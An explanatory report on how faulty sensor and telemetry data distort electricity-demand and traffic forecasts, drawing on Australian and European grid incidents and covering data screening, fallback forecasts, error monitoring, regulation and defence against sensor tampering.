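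On a freeway, ramp signals let vehicles join one at a time to keep traffic within the road's capacity. Say the road can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour and the forecast for the main carriageway is 5,400. The signal can then let in 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. If the detectors undercount by 10%, the forecast falls to 4,860 and the signal lets in 1,140. The true total is then 6,540, and the road jams. If they overcount by 5%, the signal lets in only 330, and drivers queue on the ramp while the freeway has room. Route advice software may also send drivers into a jam if it keeps repeating a failed detector's last reading of 60 miles an hour.

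### Documented cases on power grids

The clearest case of a sensor fault spoiling a load forecast comes from Western Australia. On 4 April 2025, the reading of a Kwinana battery's power draw froze. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses that reading to calculate demand, so its forecasting system sent wrong demand forecasts to the program that sets prices and tells power stations how much to produce. This continued for nearly 39 hours, until 22:50 the next day, according to AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* for that month. AEMO concluded that the error materially affected prices, but it let the original results stand because it had no correct forecasts to substitute for the wrong ones. For the same reason, the size of the forecast error is unknown.

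The demand figure probably excludes battery charging. If so, a reading stuck at 100 MW would make demand look 100 MW too low whenever the battery had stopped charging. The cause was a mistake in updating the telemetry, the system that carries live readings to the control room. The report doesn't specify the type of forecasting model, but a neural network would have received the same wrong demand figure.

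On 9 December 2024, suspect data from one generating unit, Guthega, made calculated demand in eastern Australia wrong by a total of about 6,125 megawatt-hours in 85 minutes, according to an AEMO finding quoted in Corbet's *Suspect SCADA drove data discrepancy on 9th December 2024*. The error averaged more than 4,300 MW. Guthega is a small hydroelectric station, so the way the software handled its reading must have caused most of the error. At one point, AEMO's target for the link between Victoria and New South Wales was 1,255 MW in one direction, while 1,595 MW was flowing in the other.

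A smaller error can last much longer. In early 2024, AEMO's demand calculation left out a new generator, so the operator scheduled an average of 146 MW too little generation for about 100 hours, according to *Missing megawatts and phantom generation*, an article on the Australian market analysis site WattClarity.

Frozen readings in Europe had the most serious physical consequences, although they affected a control system and not a forecast. On 9 January 2019, a communication line failed and the power-flow readings for four lines between Germany and Austria stopped changing. The German controller's estimate of its imbalance was wrong by up to 1,000 MW for the next 44 hours, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). On the second evening, the error coincided with a routine swing in supply, and grid frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz to 49.808 Hz.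 The French system automatically cut off about 1,700 MW of industrial load.

Such errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. In the year to September 2024, AEMO identified 1,246 five-minute intervals in Western Australia, 1.2% of the total, in which wrong inputs had distorted prices, according to its *Annual Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024). Only eight of them involved faulty telemetry that distorted the demand forecast. The count leaves out errors that moved no price by more than 10%, so it is a poor guide to how common smaller faults are. AEMO reports that readings from four more facilities froze in May 2025. In eastern Australia, AEMO listed 18 incidents involving telemetry failure in just under three years, according to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch*.

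These cases all come from electricity grids. For roads, the studies discussed so far used simulated faults, so the practical consequences of a bad traffic forecast are much less certain.

### Checks before the forecast

An energy company can check a household's half-hourly readings against the meter's running total. Suppose the total rose by 10 kilowatt-hours in a day, but the 46 half-hourly readings that arrived add up to only 9.4. The household must have used the other 0.6 in the two missing half-hours. The software can divide that amount according to the household's usual pattern and mark both values as estimates. This keeps the day's total correct, which a general imputation model doesn't guarantee. But the check has to wait until the meter reconnects, so it improves the training data more than tonight's forecast.

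Grid-level data have no such running total to check against. The software that Zhu and colleagues describe splits a load series into a trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder. It also removes outliers and fills gaps with the previous week's values if the series has a weekly cycle. The deployed systems cut the average error by 39.8% to 77.0% compared with the methods they replaced. That comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the cleaning step contributed.

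A sensor health flag marks a reading as suspect, but it helps only if the program that receives the reading acts on the flag. AEMO's system had flagged the Guthega data, but the demand calculation still went wrong. Operators should send the flag to the forecasting system with the reading, so that the system can mask the reading or switch to another input.

Operators also need a flag for data that stops arriving. The readings from the German–Austrian lines were sent only when they changed, so a dead link looked the same as a steady flow. As a precaution, the controller was supposed to receive two separate values for each line, but the system made both from a single reading, so they always agreed and made the data look more reliable than they were. A regular signal that the link is working would distinguish a dead link from a steady flow, provided that somebody receives an alarm when the signal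 stops. In January 2021, AEMO's systems detected a 15.7-second delay in such a signal at 13:47, but no alarm was attached to it, and AEMO's eastern telemetry failed completely at 15:46, according to its *Final Report* (2021).

Plausibility limits catch values that can't be true. In September 2024, AEMO's estimate of rooftop solar output in Western Australia froze at 1,906.3 MW for almost six days (AEMO, *Affected Dispatch Interval Report*, 2024). The error distorted prices in 992 dispatch intervals, about 80% of all those affected that year. Because 1,906.3 MW is a reasonable figure at midday, a fixed maximum would have missed the error, but a rule that solar output must be zero after dark would have caught it on the first evening.

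Limits that are too tight reject accurate readings of real events. A heatwave can push load above every value in the training data, and a crash can stop traffic within a minute. Holding an unusual reading for comparison with other measurements is therefore safer than deleting it at once. Operators can delete impossible values, such as negative traffic counts, immediately.

### A screening procedure for hourly demand

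*Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for cleaning the hourly demand figures that US balancing authorities report to the government. In the records up to September 2019, 2.2% of the values were missing and another 0.5% were negative or looked wrong. The procedure screens each authority's series in two passes.

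The first pass removes the crudest errors:

1. zero or negative demand;
2. the third and any later value in a run of identical values;
3. values more than about ten times the median;
4. the hours immediately before and after those extreme values.

The second pass compares each remaining value with what is normal for that time of day in the surrounding days. It removes values far above or below that level, isolated jumps away from both neighbouring hours, and values surrounded by many already rejected. This pass comes second because gross errors still in the data would distort the estimate of what is normal.

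Ruggles and colleagues then filled the gaps using demand patterns from the same authority and from the others. To test this method, they hid some valid values and compared the estimates with them. The average error was 3.5%.

Such a procedure would help with some of the errors in the Australian cases. Corbet reports that recorded demand in Victoria dropped by 3,100 MW in five minutes at the end of the December 2024 incident, which a test for jumps should easily catch. But a steady shortfall of 146 MW would look normal in every hour. The frozen battery reading would probably also go undetected, because the demand total kept changing even though the battery reading did not. To catch it, the operator would have to test each input for identical values, as well as the total.

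The second pass also uses later hours to judge earlier ones, so it suits a training archive better than live data.

### A simpler forecast to fall back on

When too many inputs fail, a simpler forecast that doesn't need them can be more accurate than the main model. On METR-LA, the weekly-average forecast's error is about a third higher than the independent network STID's, so a road operator should switch to the weekly average once faults raise STID's error by more than about a third. Ramp signals can likewise return to a fixed rate for each time of day.

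The loss of AEMO's telemetry in January 2021 tested several fallbacks at once. It lasted about 55 minutes, and the grid remained secure throughout:

| Forecast | What it used during the outage | Effect reported by AEMO |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly demand | Generators' output targets, as an estimate of demand | Minimal |
| Five-minute demand | Past demand and supply in the previous interval | Moderate deviations in three states |
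| Wind and solar, 63 sites | Weather forecasts alone | Could not be measured |
| Renewable output, 11 sites | The last target received | Not stated |
| Plants that forecast their own output | Their own systems, as usual | None |

The half-hourly method worked because generators mostly follow their targets, so the targets add up to roughly the true demand. AEMO warns that the method stays reasonably accurate only for a limited time.

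Repeating the last good value worked less well in Australia, where AEMO's system could hold some values for up to 72 hours, including the limits on how much power certain lines could carry. Two of those limits in Queensland stopped updating and restricted the output of several generators. AEMO considers this the main cause of a price spike to 15,000 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. Operators should therefore set a maximum time for repeating each kind of reading, based on how quickly the true value can change.

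A fallback also needs a trigger. On 19 August 2025, a software fault at a forecasting company set the predicted output of 34 Australian renewable plants to zero, according to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. The plants kept running, and about 1,550 MW of surplus power pushed up the grid frequency, which reached 50.21 Hz according to AEMO's account (WattClarity, 2025). The problem ended when the company withdrew its forecasts and AEMO's own took over. The switch could have happened at once if the forecasts had been missing, but the zeros looked like valid predictions. A rule that flagged simultaneous drops to zero in the forecasts for dozens of plants would have provided a trigger.

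By contrast, AEMO's own wind and solar forecasts stopped on 11 March 2025, and values based on telemetry replaced them until the next morning, according to WattClarity's *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* (2025). This fallback would have been little use if the telemetry had also failed, so the main forecast and its fallback should share as few inputs as possible.

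### Human review and error monitoring

People can spot faults that automatic checks miss, but they need to know which inputs a forecast depends on. The software from Zhu and colleagues compares a forecast with the load on a similar past day and divides the difference among the inputs. For example, if a feeder's forecast is 95 kW and its load on the similar day was 80 kW, the software might attribute 5 kW of the difference to the temperature and 10 kW to the latest reading. The reviewer then knows how much of the difference comes from that reading.

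Reviewers also need an independent measurement. In January 2019, European operators noticed the low frequency the morning after the readings froze. That night, the German operator phoned its neighbours to compare the flows on their shared lines, and the figures seemed to match. It found the fault only the next morning, when it compared the values entering its controller with readings from a different point.

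Error monitoring tracks the gap between each forecast and the reading that follows. A growing gap can mean that the sensor has failed or that demand has really changed, and each case needs a different response. If a feeder's load rises from 80 to 112 kW and the total from its household meters also rises by about 32 kW, the change is probably real, and the operator should train the forecasting model on the new readings. If the household total hasn't changed, the feeder's meter is more likely to be at fault, and the operator should exclude its readings from the next round of training. Traffic operators can make a similar check by comparing the vehicle count at one detector with the count at the next.

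Operators can also check whether their data are physically consistent. In 2019, the European operators' calculated imbalances pointed to a slight surplus of power, but the low frequency showed a shortage, so at least one of the inputs had to be wrong.

Small, steady errors show up only when forecast errors are averaged over many days. From February 2023 to December 2024, the forecast of demand net of wind and solar on the public website of CAISO, California's grid operator, was between 40 and 586 MW too low. CAISO's *Correction to Net Load Forecast on Today’s Outlook effective 12/11/24* (2024) attributes the error to a calculation that counted some renewable output by mistake. Suppose a forecast's daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 300 MW. A constant error of 100 MW would not stand out on any one day, but the average of 36 days has a standard deviation of only 300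 ÷ √36, or 50 MW, so the error would begin to stand out after about five weeks. CAISO did not correct the old forecasts, so the error is still there for anyone who uses them as a baseline for a new model.

### What the rules require

In the United States, reliability standard TOP-010-1(i), written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a procedure for judging the quality of real-time grid data, showing that quality to control-room staff and resolving problems with whoever supplies the data. They must also have a monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails. A crash in the alarm software was one of the first failures in AEMO's 2021 outage.

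The standard doesn't set a maximum error for load forecasts. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that the industry has no standard for forecast accuracy and should have one. In Europe, grid operators' measures since 2019 include data quality tests and best practice for detecting frozen readings, according to ENTSO-E.

Western Australia's market rules provide for correcting prices that were based on faulty data. If an input was clearly wrong and correcting it would change a price by more than 10%, the market operator, AEMO, replaces the results with those of an earlier run based on sound data. Since January 2025, if no earlier run is suitable, AEMO can also correct the inputs and run the calculation again. This corrects the payments, but by then the power stations have already followed the original instructions.

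The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An ordinary load forecaster probably falls outside this category, because operators need it to schedule power stations and it doesn't directly protect anything. A forecaster used only for route advice probably falls outside it too. A forecaster that automatically disconnects customers to protect an overloaded line, or lowers speed limits before a predicted queue, is more likely to count as a safety component.

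For high-risk systems, the Act requires training, validation and test data to be as complete and free of errors as possible for their purpose. The system must also withstand faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning in use, the developer must limit the risk that the system's biased output spoils its later training. Operators must also, among other duties, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control are suitable.

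These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including electricity supply and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

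### Deliberate tampering

Defences against random faults may fail against an attacker who chooses the errors. Random errors partly cancel and sometimes produce an impossible value, whereas an attacker can make small changes that all push the forecast in the same direction and stay within every limit. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied changes that were too small to raise a detector's alarm rate. Training the forecaster on such changes reduced the resulting error by at most 10%. An attacker who controls several sensors could also make them agree, so comparing neighbouring sensors would not reveal the attack. Operators therefore need to secure the devices and data links, and to keep at least one measurement that doesn't pass through the same system.
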